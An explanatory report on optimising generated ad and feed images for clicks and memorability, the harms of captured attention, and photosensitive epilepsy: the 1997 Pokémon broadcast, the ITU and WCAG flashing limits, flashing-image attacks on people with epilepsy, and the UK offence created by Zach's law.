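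In an offline test, models picked which of two images of the same product had the higher click rate. A model trained for the task was right 59.6% of the time, while GPT and Gemini did no better than chance. Gemini could apparently improve an advertisement even though it couldn't tell which of two finished ones would get a higher click rate.

Gemini's gain in clicks was eight times as large as that of ordinary DPO, but four automatic judges of image quality ranked Gemini's pictures lower on average.

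### Training on predicted clicks

Collecting real clicks is slow, so Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on 1.15 million pairs of advertising images to predict which image in a pair would have the higher click rate. A prompt model then wrote two background descriptions for each product, a generator made an image from each, and the reward model selected the one with the higher predicted click rate as the preferred example for direct preference optimization (DPO).

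The reward model was right on 58.6% of 1,528 test pairs. If its predictions and the click rates both followed bell curves, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.27 between them, roughly half that of the proxy in the worked example. Using such a proxy to choose the best of 80 images would work about as well as choosing the best of two or three by their true click rates.

The proxy may be somewhat better than this suggests, because click rates are noisy. Some test images may have been shown as few as 1,000 times. At a click rate of 1.5%, that is only 15 clicks, and chance alone would typically shift the number by about a quarter. The click rates of the two images in a pair needed to differ by only 5%, so the reward model may sometimes have been right when the recorded clicks favored the wrong image.

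Training on predicted clicks also made the model more likely to give products unsuitable backgrounds. Advertising professionals judged the backgrounds for 1,000 products, and the share that suited the product fell from 84% to 60% over five rounds of ordinary DPO. For example, if sporty backgrounds attracted clicks for running shoes, the model could start using them for cosmetics too.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added training pairs in which the same description appeared once with the right product and once with altered product information. This taught the model to fit the background to the product, and 80% of backgrounds still suited their products after five rounds.

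In a live test, the click rate was 7.4% higher than with the untuned model, while ordinary DPO raised it by 5.7%. Since ordinary DPO still raised real clicks, the poor backgrounds were a side effect of the search and not over-optimisation in the strict sense. But people had removed mismatched images before the test, so it does not show how shoppers would have reacted to them.

In a separate test with more than 60 million showings, adding the generated images to the platform raised clicks by 2%. Zhang and colleagues' later test of the same method found a gain of only 0.2%. The two tests used different baselines and procedures, so a percentage gain from either paper is hard to interpret without knowing what was compared.

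More rounds of revision may not help much either. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) found that one round of rewriting advertising text raised its predicted reward and that further rounds added little.

### Different pictures for different viewers

A picture with a high average click rate may still put off some shoppers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Size, Many Fits*, divided the people who had viewed each product into as many as five groups and generated a separate image for each group. In a week-long test on 10,000 products, the click rate was 1.46% for the model before preference training, 1.48% after preference training without information about the groups, and 1.54% after the same kind of training with that information.

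Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Your Ad*, personalise an advertisement's picture and text using an individual's past clicks. They built a dataset of 1.1 million users with an average of more than 16 recorded clicks each. The generator learns to produce an advertisement similar to one the person clicked.

The video platform Kuaishou has applied the idea to video advertisements. In *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model predicts what will interest a user, and other models make a video advertisement to match. The reward combines real clicks, likes and purchases with predicted engagement. Advertising revenue rose by 1.87% over a strong existing system, but a better method of describing videos raised it by 0.90% without any generated videos. Generation and the training that went with it therefore added about one percentage point.

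### Memorable images

Researchers had steered a generator towards memorable pictures several years earlier. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used BigGAN, the object generator in several of the brain experiments, and a proxy called MemNet that predicts how well people will remember an image. They looked for a single direction in the generator's latent space that would make any picture more memorable:

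*z*′ = *z* + *αθ*

Here *z* is the original latent vector, *θ* is the learned direction and *α* is the distance moved. The program adjusted *θ* until moving a picture by *α* changed its predicted memorability by about *α*.

The researchers then tested people's memory. They made five versions of each of 1,500 pictures, with *α* from −0.2 to 0.2. Online participants watched a stream of images, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key when they recognised one from earlier. At least 34 other images separated a test picture from its repeat, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

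Each increase of 0.1 in *α* multiplied the odds of recognition by about 1.2, so the odds for the most memorable versions were about 2.2 times those for the least memorable. For example, if people recognised 60% of the least memorable versions, they would recognise about 76% of the most memorable. The more memorable versions tended to show a larger, more central object in brighter colours. They were not detectably easier to tell apart from photographs, so people probably did not remember them for looking fake.

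This is good evidence that optimising a proxy can change what people remember. It does not show that the pictures would get more clicks or hold anyone's gaze, because the stream showed every image for the same length of time.

Later work has mostly reported larger or more flexible effects on predicted scores. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) found directions along which predicted memorability rose by 0.90 per unit of *α*, compared with 0.52 for GANalyze. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) trained a diffusion model to make pictures of teapots more memorable, and it too used a predictor to measure the result.

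*CogBlender* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets a user request levels of memorability, valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a viewer feels) on scales from 0 to 1. In a test of valence and arousal, its average errors were 0.26 and 0.30, compared with 0.28 and 0.32 for a current commercial generator given the request in words. The advantage over a plain prompt is small, and these figures come from models that predict people's reactions.

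### Social feeds as an undirected search

A feed can work like an evolutionary search even if nobody designed it as one. Many accounts post generated clips, the platform shows some clips to far more people than others, and the accounts copy the ones that did well. The search's objective is whatever the platform ranks clips by. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), the core of a typical ranking algorithm adds up predictions of likes, comments, shares and time spent, but no real platform optimises only for these.

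Platforms also run deliberate searches on a smaller scale. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a program that chooses a still image to advertise each video. It estimates how often people click on each candidate image, updates the estimates as they respond, and gradually favours the images they click more often.

The undirected search depends on people having a reason to copy successful images. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre generated images. The creators learned to make these images from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram, so a successful style could spread quickly between accounts.

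Content farms now automate much of this work. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network with signs of AI in its scripts, pictures, narration and thumbnails. Individual videos had from hundreds to millions of views. In *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, the Futurism reporter Wilkins (2026) found content farms making thousands of patriotic clips about the US war against Iran.

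Some clips seem designed to produce the responses that feeds count. *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments That Make It Clear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes videos of AI-generated young women who ask viewers to comment or leave a heart. One video received almost 1,000 comments, many of them apparently from men who thought the woman was real.

Other clips are violent or cruel. Christian (2026) reported in *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* that Facebook was hosting huge numbers of such videos and that its owner, Meta, was removing few of them. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, found violent generated clips on TikTok, including some about fruit and vegetables, even though TikTok bans violent content. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* attributed one account's stream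 of videos of fake immigration raids to the rewards the account got from Facebook's algorithm.

This reporting shows that generated clips can reach very large audiences and that some operators produce them in bulk. View counts within one network also vary hugely, which is what selection would produce. But popular violent clips do not prove that the ranking favours violence, because reporters tend to find clips that have already spread and see few of the violent ones that nobody watched.

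To measure selection, a researcher would need a random sample of uploads and the number of views for each kind of clip. Changing the ranking for some users could then separate the algorithm's effect from what people would have looked for anyway. To test whether the search improves over time, the researcher would also need to follow the same accounts and see whether their clips became more extreme after extreme ones did well.

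### When captured attention is a harm

Most of the click gains in advertising look like ordinary persuasion. Lu and colleagues' result amounts to eight extra clicks per 10,000 showings, and a shopper who clicks still has to decide whether to buy. Shops have long arranged their windows to draw people in. If a clearer picture helps someone notice a product they want, the extra click benefits both the shopper and the seller.

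This argument assumes that people click because the picture informed them. Chen and colleagues warn that an unsuitable background can mislead shoppers, and a click from a misled shopper counts the same as any other. Data on purchases, returns and complaints would help to distinguish informed clicks from misled ones. Zhang and colleagues report clicks and a projected 117 million yuan in extra annual revenue, which shows a benefit to the company but not whether shoppers gained or lost.

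The argument from consumer choice is also weaker for compulsive use, in which a person keeps watching or buying despite wanting to stop. Compulsion and enjoyment both raise watch time, and they can't always be told apart in an average. Eight extra clicks per 10,000 could come from shoppers in general or mainly from a few who find such pictures hard to resist.

Each user profile in Lu and colleagues' system has 20 entries, one of which records whether the person tends to buy on impulse, and some of the training instructions tell the model to consider that entry. The published results do not show that the system exploits impulsive buyers. But if a particular style of picture gets more clicks from them, training on clicks will favour that style.

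People may keep watching something that horrifies them, so a feed that ranks clips partly by time spent could promote a distressing one without measuring distress. The viewer may not have chosen to watch it. The search for frightening pictures, by contrast, needed viewers to report their fear.

The defence that people choose what they look at is weakest for children. A young child may not recognise an advertisement or know that a video is generated, and is less able than an adult to judge when to stop. So evidence that adults willingly click on something is a poor reason to show it to children.

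A rise in clicks is weak evidence of a benefit, though it is not a harm in itself. A platform could learn more by asking a sample of viewers the next day whether they were glad they had watched, and reporting the answers separately for children and the heaviest users.

### Limits in the reward, reviews and viewer controls

Developers can build limits into the objective. Cheng and colleagues subtract a penalty when a video falls below a minimum for quality or for its match to the user's interests:

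*R* = *F* − *λ*₁ max(0, *τ*₁ − *Q*) − *λ*₂ max(0, *τ*₂ − *A*)

*F* is the reward from user feedback, *Q* is the quality and *A* is the match. The thresholds *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the minimums for quality and match, and the program adjusts the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ during training. A video that meets both minimums gets no penalty, so training can then focus on increasing *F*.

Other systems include more measures in a weighted total. *CutAgent* (2026), which plans video advertisements, gives 60% of the weight to predicted clicks, 25% to correct formatting and 15% to variety. *RELATE* (2026), a system for advertising text, includes a reward for risk control as well as rewards for length, format and correctness.

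These limits can stop a search from producing broken or irrelevant advertisements. They protect viewers less, because a polished video that closely matches someone's interests could still encourage compulsive watching. In the Pinterest tests, a revenue-only strategy involved a trade-off with user satisfaction, so a limit that protects viewers may cost the platform money.

Review before publication can catch some problems that the reward misses. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both had professionals check images before shoppers saw them. Lu and colleagues describe a safety filter and labels on generated images, but a filter for clearly inappropriate content would not detect an advertisement that is merely too tempting.

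Automated review can cover more advertisements. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that checks advertisements against a platform's rules, missed violations at a rate 35.2% lower than the comparison system in a live test, with results checked by human experts. Such a system can only enforce the rules it has, so a platform would need to audit its own ranking to find out whether permitted content was doing harm. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) proposes changes to prompts, the processing pipeline and how developers evaluate these recommendation systems.

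Viewers have some controls of their own, such as the "Seems Like AI Slop" button that LinkedIn has introduced, according to 404 Media's *AI Slop* page. How much such a button helps depends on what the platform does with the reports. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, found that Meta initially judged generated videos of coaches abusing young athletes to be within its rules. Meta reversed this decision after the publication followed up, an option that most people who report a video do not have.

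## The 1997 Pokémon broadcast and the limits on flashing images

Flashing pictures can cause an epileptic seizure in a susceptible viewer, whether or not the viewer finds them interesting or frightening. In the best-known case, on 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the children's cartoon *Pocket Monsters*, known elsewhere as *Pokémon*, in which large areas of the screen alternated between red and blue 12 times a second. Afterwards, 685 children went to hospital. Nobody had searched for a harmful sequence, and Japan's broadcasters did not issue guidelines on flashing until the following year.

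### What happened in Japan

The children fell ill about 20 minutes into the half-hour programme, according to Reuters' *Japan Kids' Cartoon Triggers Seizures*. The flashing lasted four seconds according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, but six seconds according to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*.

The number of seizures is less certain than the number of hospital visits, but it was probably between 100 and several hundred. Salon's *Dangerous cartoons* (1999) reported that all 685 patients had seizures, but some had only other symptoms. *Photosensitive fits elicited by TV animation* (1998) examined 20 patients, of whom 13 had had a convulsion and seven had mainly felt sick or vomited. If the same proportion of the 685 had convulsions, the total would be about 445, though doctors probably chose the more serious cases for such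 tests. HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* says only that more than 100 children and adults had seizures.

Most people who had a seizure during the cartoon had no reason to expect one. Only 24% had ever had a seizure before (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005, *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures*), so at most about a quarter had known epilepsy.

Researchers later followed up many of the people affected. HealthDay reports that many of those who had further seizures already had an epilepsy diagnosis, and that others developed epilepsy later but would probably have done so even without seeing the programme. Confirming this would require comparing them with equally susceptible children who missed the episode.

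Far more children reported milder symptoms. In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew put the total at more than 12,000 and argue that photosensitive epilepsy explains only a tiny fraction of the cases. They attribute the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety produces real symptoms that spread through a group. They say dramatic news reports about a few genuine seizures triggered this illness.

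This is plausible for many of the milder cases, especially those that began after the news. But the news reports repeated the clip, as Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024) point out in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, so some of the later cases could have been further reactions to the flashing. Flashing can also cause headaches, dizziness and nausea without a seizure. The seizures are not in serious doubt, since 12 of the 20 patients in the 1998 study had an abnormal brain response when tested.

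### Who is susceptible

Light flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people, according to *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. The foundation's 2005 review gave that figure only for people aged 5 to 24, and estimated 1 in 10,000 for the whole population. Both estimates are uncertain because few people are tested unless they have already had a seizure.

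Even at the higher rate, a test audience of 1,000 people would have about a 78% chance of including nobody who is susceptible.

To test for photosensitivity, doctors record a person's EEG while a lamp flashes at different rates. They look for the photoparoxysmal response, which is much more common than photosensitive seizures. Estimates of its prevalence in the general population range from 0.3% to 8%, and a study of 743 healthy children found it in 8.3%. Among 35 people who had had a seizure while playing a video game, only 52% showed the response, so the test also misses people.

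Photosensitivity most often appears in adolescence, at an average age of about 14, and is up to twice as common in girls and women. Flashing is therefore particularly risky in a children's cartoon. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Frequently asked questions and answers on Visually-Provoked (Photosensitive) epilepsy*, say that about half of photosensitive people outgrow the risk. An older study found that about 70% remained photosensitive, but Fisher and colleagues, in their 2022 review, consider that study difficult to interpret, partly because it included many members of the same families.

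### How flashing could start a seizure

The same review describes the mechanisms as "largely unknown". The available evidence suggests that a seizure requires a large part of the visual cortex to respond strongly while its neurons fire in synchrony. Regular flashing can cause both. Stripes that drift steadily in one direction are uncomfortable and produce a large blood-oxygen response, but they do not provoke seizures, presumably because the neurons do not fire in synchrony. A picture can therefore be very uncomfortable, like the striped designs that score highly on computed measures of discomfort, without carrying the same risk of a seizure.

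People with photosensitive epilepsy seem to have an unusually excitable visual cortex. Pictures and flashes evoke larger electrical responses in them than in other people. They are also more likely than other people with epilepsy to see spots of light when researchers stimulate the visual cortex with weak magnetic pulses. To cause a seizure, the excitation apparently has to spread beyond a critical area of cortex, which differs from person to person. This would explain why a small flashing object is less dangerous than a flashing screen.

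Another proposal is that photosensitive epilepsy is linked to gamma oscillations, rhythms in the brain's electrical activity faster than about 30 cycles a second. Hermes and colleagues suggested this in 2017 because the kinds of picture that provoke seizures also evoke strong gamma oscillations. Other studies support a link. Visual stimuli evoke stronger gamma activity in photosensitive patients than in other people. In a comparison of ten patients with eight controls, the patients' gamma activity was more synchronised just before a photoparoxysmal response.

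Gamma oscillations may not cause the seizures. Gamma activity partly reflects neurons inhibiting their neighbours, so it could be a sign that the cortex is restraining its response. A strong stimulus might also produce the oscillations and the seizure independently. A better test of this would change the oscillations while keeping the picture the same. Even if the oscillations are only a by-product, they could help doctors identify susceptible people without provoking an abnormal response.

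Colour also matters. According to Salon, Japanese researchers found evidence that the rapid changes between blue and red provoked the seizures, and they thought they might have identified a new type of epilepsy related to colour sensitivity. Deep red light is especially likely to provoke seizures, possibly because it excites one of the eye's three types of colour receptor without the inhibition that the other two normally produce.

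The television sets may have contributed too. Researchers measured the sets in the homes of 13 photosensitive children. The sets of children who had seizures during the episode gave off more light at the far red end of the spectrum than the other children's sets. They were all cathode-ray tube sets, and modern screens do not produce such deep red light.

The risk from coloured flicker may depend on how much the two colours differ, as well as on whether one is red. In a reanalysis of one experiment, the size of that difference accounted for 75% of the variation in photoparoxysmal responses. If that result holds up, rules that single out red could miss some hazardous pairs of other colours.

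### The international broadcast guidance

Britain already had guidelines in 1997, which it introduced after a 1993 advertisement for instant noodles caused seizures in at least three people. The main international document is now *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023), also known as BT.1702-3, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It is advice that countries and broadcasters can adopt.

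The guidance defines a flash as a pair of opposing changes in luminance, such as an increase followed by a decrease. How large the changes have to be depends on the darker of the two images:

- If the darker image is below 160 cd/m², the difference must be at least 20 cd/m².
- If the darker image is at or above 160 cd/m², the contrast must exceed 1/17. This applies only to high-dynamic-range video, which can show much brighter highlights than standard video.

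The contrast is the difference between the two luminances divided by their sum:

(*L*high − *L*low) / (*L*high + *L*low)

The two rules give the same limit at 160 cd/m², because a change from 160 to 180 gives 20/340, or 1/17. Above that brightness, the permitted difference grows with the brightness of the image. If the darker image is at 500 cd/m², the brighter one must exceed 562.5 before the change counts.

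A change to or from a saturated red is potentially harmful whatever the luminance.

One, two or three isolated flashes are acceptable. A sequence breaks the guidance only if it fails two further tests:

1. The areas flashing at the same time add up to more than 25% of the screen.
2. There are more than three flashes within any one-second period.

Quick cuts between shots count as flashes if they make parts of the screen alternate in this way.

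Regular patterns have their own limits, which only some national authorities use. A pattern may be harmful if it has more than five pairs of clearly visible light and dark stripes, and the stripes differ in luminance by as much as the two halves of a flash. Stationary stripes may cover up to 40% of the screen, so even a still picture can exceed the limit. The limit falls to 25% if the stripes flash, oscillate, change direction or reverse their contrast. Stripes that flow smoothly in one direction are exempt, which fits the evidence about drifting patterns. The limits also apply to curved stripes and rows of dots.

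The guidance also warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be a risk even when it meets all the limits, since the danger may build up over time. But it sets no stricter limits for long sequences, so a producer has to judge how much caution is enough.

### A worked check of a video signal

A video file stores brightness as code numbers, and equal steps in the code do not produce equal steps in luminance. In standard-range video with 10-bit codes, black is 64 and white is 940. The guidance assumes that white appears on the screen at 200 cd/m². Its table of values then follows this curve, where *D* is the code and *L* the luminance:

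*L* = 200 × ((*D* − 64) / 876)²·⁴

The first test is whether the difference reaches 20 cd/m²:

| Codes | Luminance (cd/m²) | Difference (cd/m²) | Does the change count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 500 | 20.1 and 37.5 | 17.4 | No |
| 400 and 520 | 20.1 and 41.7 | 21.7 | Yes |
| 200 and 340 | 2.3 and 12.5 | 10.2 | No |
| 800 and 880 | 131.7 and 168.7 | 37.0 | Yes |

A step of 80 codes in a bright scene counts even though a step of 140 codes in a dark one does not, so a checker has to convert the codes to luminance before comparing them.

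Suppose that part of a shot alternates between codes 400 and 520 and covers 30% of the screen. It fails the area test, so the number of flashes matters. Six changes within a second make three flashes, which is acceptable, but a seventh change would exceed the limit. If the part covered only 20% of the screen, the shot would pass however fast it flashed. A shot that alternated between codes 400 and 500 would also pass, unless one of the colours was a saturated red.

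The 1997 sequence fails every test. Its large red and blue areas alternated at four times the permitted rate, and their luminance differed by about 25 cd/m², only slightly above the limit. A somewhat duller version could have passed the luminance test, so the separate rule for red is an important safeguard.

### The web rule and the size of the screen

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Criterion 2.3.1 prohibits more than three flashes in any second unless the flashing is small or faint enough. On a screen whose white is 200 cd/m², its luminance limit is the same as the one for broadcasts. A stricter criterion, 2.3.2, prohibits more than three flashes in any second whatever their size or brightness. Accessibility laws in the United States and the European Union incorporate WCAG criteria for some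 digital products.

WCAG differs from the broadcast guidance mainly in its area limit, which is based on how much of the viewer's field of view is flashing, and so depends on the screen's size and distance. Flashing may fill no more than a quarter of any part of the view that is 10 degrees across. That is 0.006 steradians (a unit for how large an area looks from a given point), or a circle about 5 degrees across. On the 1,024 by 768 pixel screen that WCAG uses as an example, the limit is about 21,800 pixels, or less than 3% of the screen.

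Jordan and Vanderheiden used a published model to estimate how much this difference matters on a 19-inch computer screen viewed from 68 centimetres. Among people who would respond if the whole screen flashed at the most provocative brightness and rate, about 57% would still be at risk under the broadcast limit of 25% of the screen. A single flashing circle of 0.006 steradians would leave 9.8% of them at risk.

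WCAG allows several flashing areas if they are far enough apart, so the estimate for the rule as written is higher than that second figure, at up to 15.8%. All three percentages assume maximum brightness and the most provocative flash rate, so flashing that also met the other limits would trigger reactions in far fewer people.

The same model shows how much the protection from the 25% limit varies between screens:

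| Screen and viewing distance | Share of screen that fills 0.006 steradians | Estimated share still at risk under the 25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20-inch television, seven screen heights away | 21.2% | 12% |
| 6.1-inch phone at 32 cm | 10.5% | 23% |
| 65-inch television, 3.2 screen heights away | 4.5% | 42% |
| 10.1-inch tablet at 37 cm | 3.2% | 51% |
| 19-inch computer screen at 68 cm | 2.6% | 57% |
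| Virtual reality headset | 0.3% | 100% |

The 25% limit made sense for a small television across the room, but it protects viewers much less on a tablet. The tablet distance in the table is the average at which children hold one.

The estimates are rough. For a 60-inch television, the paper quotes 39% from the original modelling but gives 23% in its own table. The ranking of the screens is probably more reliable than the percentages.

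### Other disagreements between the rules

Jordan and Vanderheiden compared five sets of rules from the ITU, W3C, the British regulator Ofcom, Japan's broadcasters and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). All except Japan's allow at most three flashes a second. Japan allows five a second for up to two seconds if the change in brightness is moderate, but only three changes a second, or one and a half flashes, if they affect at least 80% of the screen.

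The evidence does not clearly favour either approach. When doctors tested photosensitive patients with a bright lamp, 3% responded at three flashes a second and 11% at five. But the lamp's flashes were much brighter than the moderate changes that Japan allows, and nobody has measured the response to those.

The rules also treat red differently. Most simply say that saturated red is hazardous, while ISO and WCAG define it as any colour in which red makes up at least 80% of the total signal:

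*R* / (*R* + *G* + *B*) ≥ 0.8

This definition covers some colours that few people would call saturated red, including a reddish orange, a pink and a shade that is nearly black. Jordan and Vanderheiden consider it the best definition available but probably too cautious for dark shades. ISO and the current WCAG also require a minimum colour difference between the two halves of a red flash. Older versions of WCAG calculated that difference differently, so the same clip could pass one version and fail another.

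Another apparent disagreement may result from wording. ITU and Ofcom exempt successive flashes that start at least about a third of a second apart. Jordan and Vanderheiden conclude that two quick flashes, a half-second pause and two more quick flashes would pass these rules but fail the others. The ITU text does not clearly support this conclusion, because the two flashes in each pair start too close together to qualify for the exemption. If all four occur within a second, they also exceed the limit of three. ITU could resolve this by rewording the exemption.

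No set of rules specifies how quickly a change has to happen to count as part of a flash. This matters more as frame rates rise, because a change that once occurred between two frames may now be spread over several, and a program that compares only neighbouring frames could miss it. Jordan and Vanderheiden suggest counting any change that takes 66 milliseconds or less, though they had no experimental data on seizures to base that figure on.

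### Bright screens and headsets

The broadcast rules assume that white on a standard screen is 200 cd/m². On a brighter screen, every difference in luminance grows in proportion. The change between codes 400 and 500, which did not count in the worked check, would reach 20 cd/m² on a screen whose white is about 230 cd/m², and 44 cd/m² on one set to 500 cd/m². Leading phones can reach 600 to 1,000 cd/m² in normal use.

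However, people rarely use that much brightness. In one study, young adults watching television at home preferred a white of about 160 cd/m² on average, and older people about 248 cd/m². In another, college-aged participants generally kept their phones below 200 cd/m², even in light as strong as outdoor shade. Jordan and Vanderheiden therefore consider the 20 cd/m² limit reasonable when the viewer's screen is unknown. When the screen and its settings are known, they recommend calculating the actual luminance.

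A dim screen may be no safer than a bright one. In a dark cinema, the eye adapts until a white of 48 cd/m² looks bright, so smaller changes in brightness may provoke a response. Scaling the limit down in proportion would give 4.8 cd/m², but nobody knows how well that would protect an audience.

A quarter of a headset's picture can fill a huge part of the wearer's view, so Jordan and Vanderheiden recommend the WCAG limit for headsets instead. In one study, flashing in a headset evoked photoparoxysmal responses much as a standard clinical test does. When Jordan and Vanderheiden wrote, the medical literature contained no specific reports of headsets causing photosensitive seizures. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and colleagues say virtual reality is not provocative in itself, but its content can be.

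### How much protection the limits give

Each limit on its own leaves some people at risk. According to the modelling behind the broadcast rules, 7% of the people who would respond to the strongest flashing might still respond at a difference of 20 cd/m². About 3% respond at three flashes a second, and 39% when flashing covers a quarter of a 60-inch television. If these sensitivities are independent, the share who would respond to flashing at all three limits is:

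0.07 × 0.03 × 0.39 ≈ 0.0008

That is less than 0.1%, close to the published estimate of 0.1% for British guidelines from 2001. But the sensitivities may well be correlated, because someone who reacts to slow flashing could also be more likely to react to faint or small flashing. Experiments have mostly varied one property at a time, so they don't show whether this is true. If the same people were the most sensitive in every respect, the share could be as high as 3%. The 2022 review by Fisher and colleagues cites a much more cautious estimate, that avoiding hazardous flashes, colours and patterns protects at least two-thirds of people.

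The rules seem to help. A Japanese study suggested that the country's guidelines reduced the number of people who had a first seizure while watching television. Better screens could also account for part of any long-term fall, since older televisions flickered even when the picture was still.

Ofcom's published decisions from 2005 to 2021 include 30 broadcasts that exceeded its limits on flashing images, and viewers submitted 80% of the complaints that led to these findings. A 2007 promotional film for the London Olympics drew 30 complaints. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* notes that the reports of seizures from the film did not include medical confirmation.

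The Epilepsy Foundation updated its advice in February 2026. In *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), an international panel advises designers of games, films, web videos and virtual reality to avoid bright patterns that flash 10 to 20 times a second, repeated flashes of colour and some kinds of stripes. The panel also warns architects that striped surfaces can provoke seizures. The advice rests on expert judgement rather than a formal systematic review. Slower flashing is not necessarily safe, given the 11% of patients who responded at five flashes a second.

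The panel says that either signal analysis or trained inspectors can identify patterns that can trigger seizures, and notes that some countries require screening. Epilepsy Action's *Creating Accessible Visual Content for People with Epilepsy* quotes an Ofcom rule that allows broadcasters to exceed the regulator's limits if they can justify it editorially, cannot reasonably avoid it and warn viewers first. Such a warning helps people who know they are photosensitive, but about three-quarters of those who had seizures during *Pocket Monsters* had never had a seizure before, which makes checks before broadcast especially important.

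Viewers can reduce the risk by watching in a well-lit room from at least two metres away. Looking away may be too slow, because people take at least 160 milliseconds to react, and a video at 60 frames a second shows nine more frames in that time. Closing the eyes generally doesn't help, since bright light passes through the eyelids. Covering one eye with a hand reduces the stimulation and can prevent a seizure.

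## Flashing images sent as attacks and the tools that detect them

People have been sending flashing images to strangers with epilepsy since at least 2008. According to the New Statesman, internet users flooded the Epilepsy Foundation's message boards that year with flashing GIFs (short looping animations), and the charity had to shut the boards down. An ordinary strobe animation could cause a seizure in a susceptible viewer, so the attackers did not need to search an image generator.

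### The attack on Kurt Eichenwald

Kurt Eichenwald is an American journalist who had written publicly about his epilepsy and often criticised Donald Trump during the 2016 election. The US District Court for the District of Maryland summarised his account of the attack in *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018). By October 2016, someone had sent him a strobe video on Twitter, but he dropped the device before it could cause a seizure. On 15 December, another account replied to one of his posts with a flashing GIF that included the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts." The GIF appeared as soon as he opened his notifications.

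Eichenwald had a severe seizure, which lasted eight minutes according to NBC DFW, a Dallas television station. His wife looked after him and called the police. He later had another seizure in his sleep, and extra medication left him sedated over the holidays and dependent on his family for routine tasks.

In March 2017, officers arrested John Rivello of Maryland. The US Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Arrested for Cyberstalking* announced a federal charge, and a grand jury indicted him for aggravated assault with a deadly weapon. Curriden's *Feds Drop Charges Against Ex-Marine in Seizure-Inducing Tweet* (2017) reported that federal prosecutors had dropped their case but the Texas assault charge remained. Raw Story's *Trump-loving troll who attacked veteran reporter Kurt Eichenwald will plead guilty* (2019) cited a Dallas newspaper's report that Rivello would plead guilty the following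 week.

Eichenwald also sued for damages. Rivello argued that sending a GIF could not be battery, because battery requires physical contact. In May 2018, the judge rejected this argument, reasoning that light from the GIF had touched Eichenwald's retina and produced the electrical signals that led to the seizure. The judge noted that other courts had treated second-hand smoke and a harmful noise over the telephone as battery.

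The ruling came before any trial, so the judge had to assume that Eichenwald's allegations were true. He decided only that such an attack would count as battery under Texas law. The lawsuit ended in September 2020 with a $100,000 judgment, which Rivello had agreed to pay, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2020).

### Attacks on epilepsy charities

Eichenwald's attacker targeted him specifically, while later attackers posted flashing images where many people with epilepsy were likely to see them. In the first week of November 2019, during National Epilepsy Awareness Month in the United States, their posts included the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter handle and epilepsy hashtags. New Atlas reported that the attack involved more than 30 accounts and that nobody knew how many people it had affected. The foundation filed criminal complaints.

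About 3% of people with epilepsy are photosensitive, according to the security news site Threatpost. An audience of 1,000 people with epilepsy would include about 30 photosensitive people, far more than an ordinary audience of that size.

Twitter then made a change to protect people sensitive to motion and flashing. In *Just plugging the hole in the social media dam is not enough*, the Epilepsy Society, a British charity, welcomed this as a first step but reported that someone had targeted its feed again that same day.

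In 2020, attackers targeted the Epilepsy Society while Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy, was raising money for it. The blogger Axbom quotes a Guardian report of about 200 apparently coordinated messages, one of which gave a follower of the charity a partial seizure. Zach was unharmed, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that other people reported seizures after engaging with the fundraiser. The charity reported the posts to the police, and Twitter removed posts or suspended the accounts responsible.

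### The UK offence

The campaign that followed led to "Zach's law", section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. It came into force on 31 January 2024 and applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person commits the offence of sending flashing images electronically if three conditions hold:

- They have no reasonable excuse for sending the images.
- It is reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy will be among the viewers, or the sender believes that a particular person whom they know or suspect to have epilepsy might see the images.
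- They intend such a person to suffer harm as a result.

A second offence covers showing someone flashing images on a device, again with intent to harm a person the offender knows or suspects has epilepsy. The maximum penalty for either offence is five years in prison, a fine, or both.

Harm means a seizure, alarm or distress, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone suffered it. Sending a link to the images can be enough to break the law. The law applies whether the images play automatically or the viewer has to press play. Healthcare professionals acting in that role are exempt, and the law does not treat the platform that carries a message as its sender.

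The Act defines flashing images as those that carry a risk of causing a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. It sets no numerical limits, so a clip that passes a technical check could still meet the definition. A court might need expert evidence to decide a borderline case.

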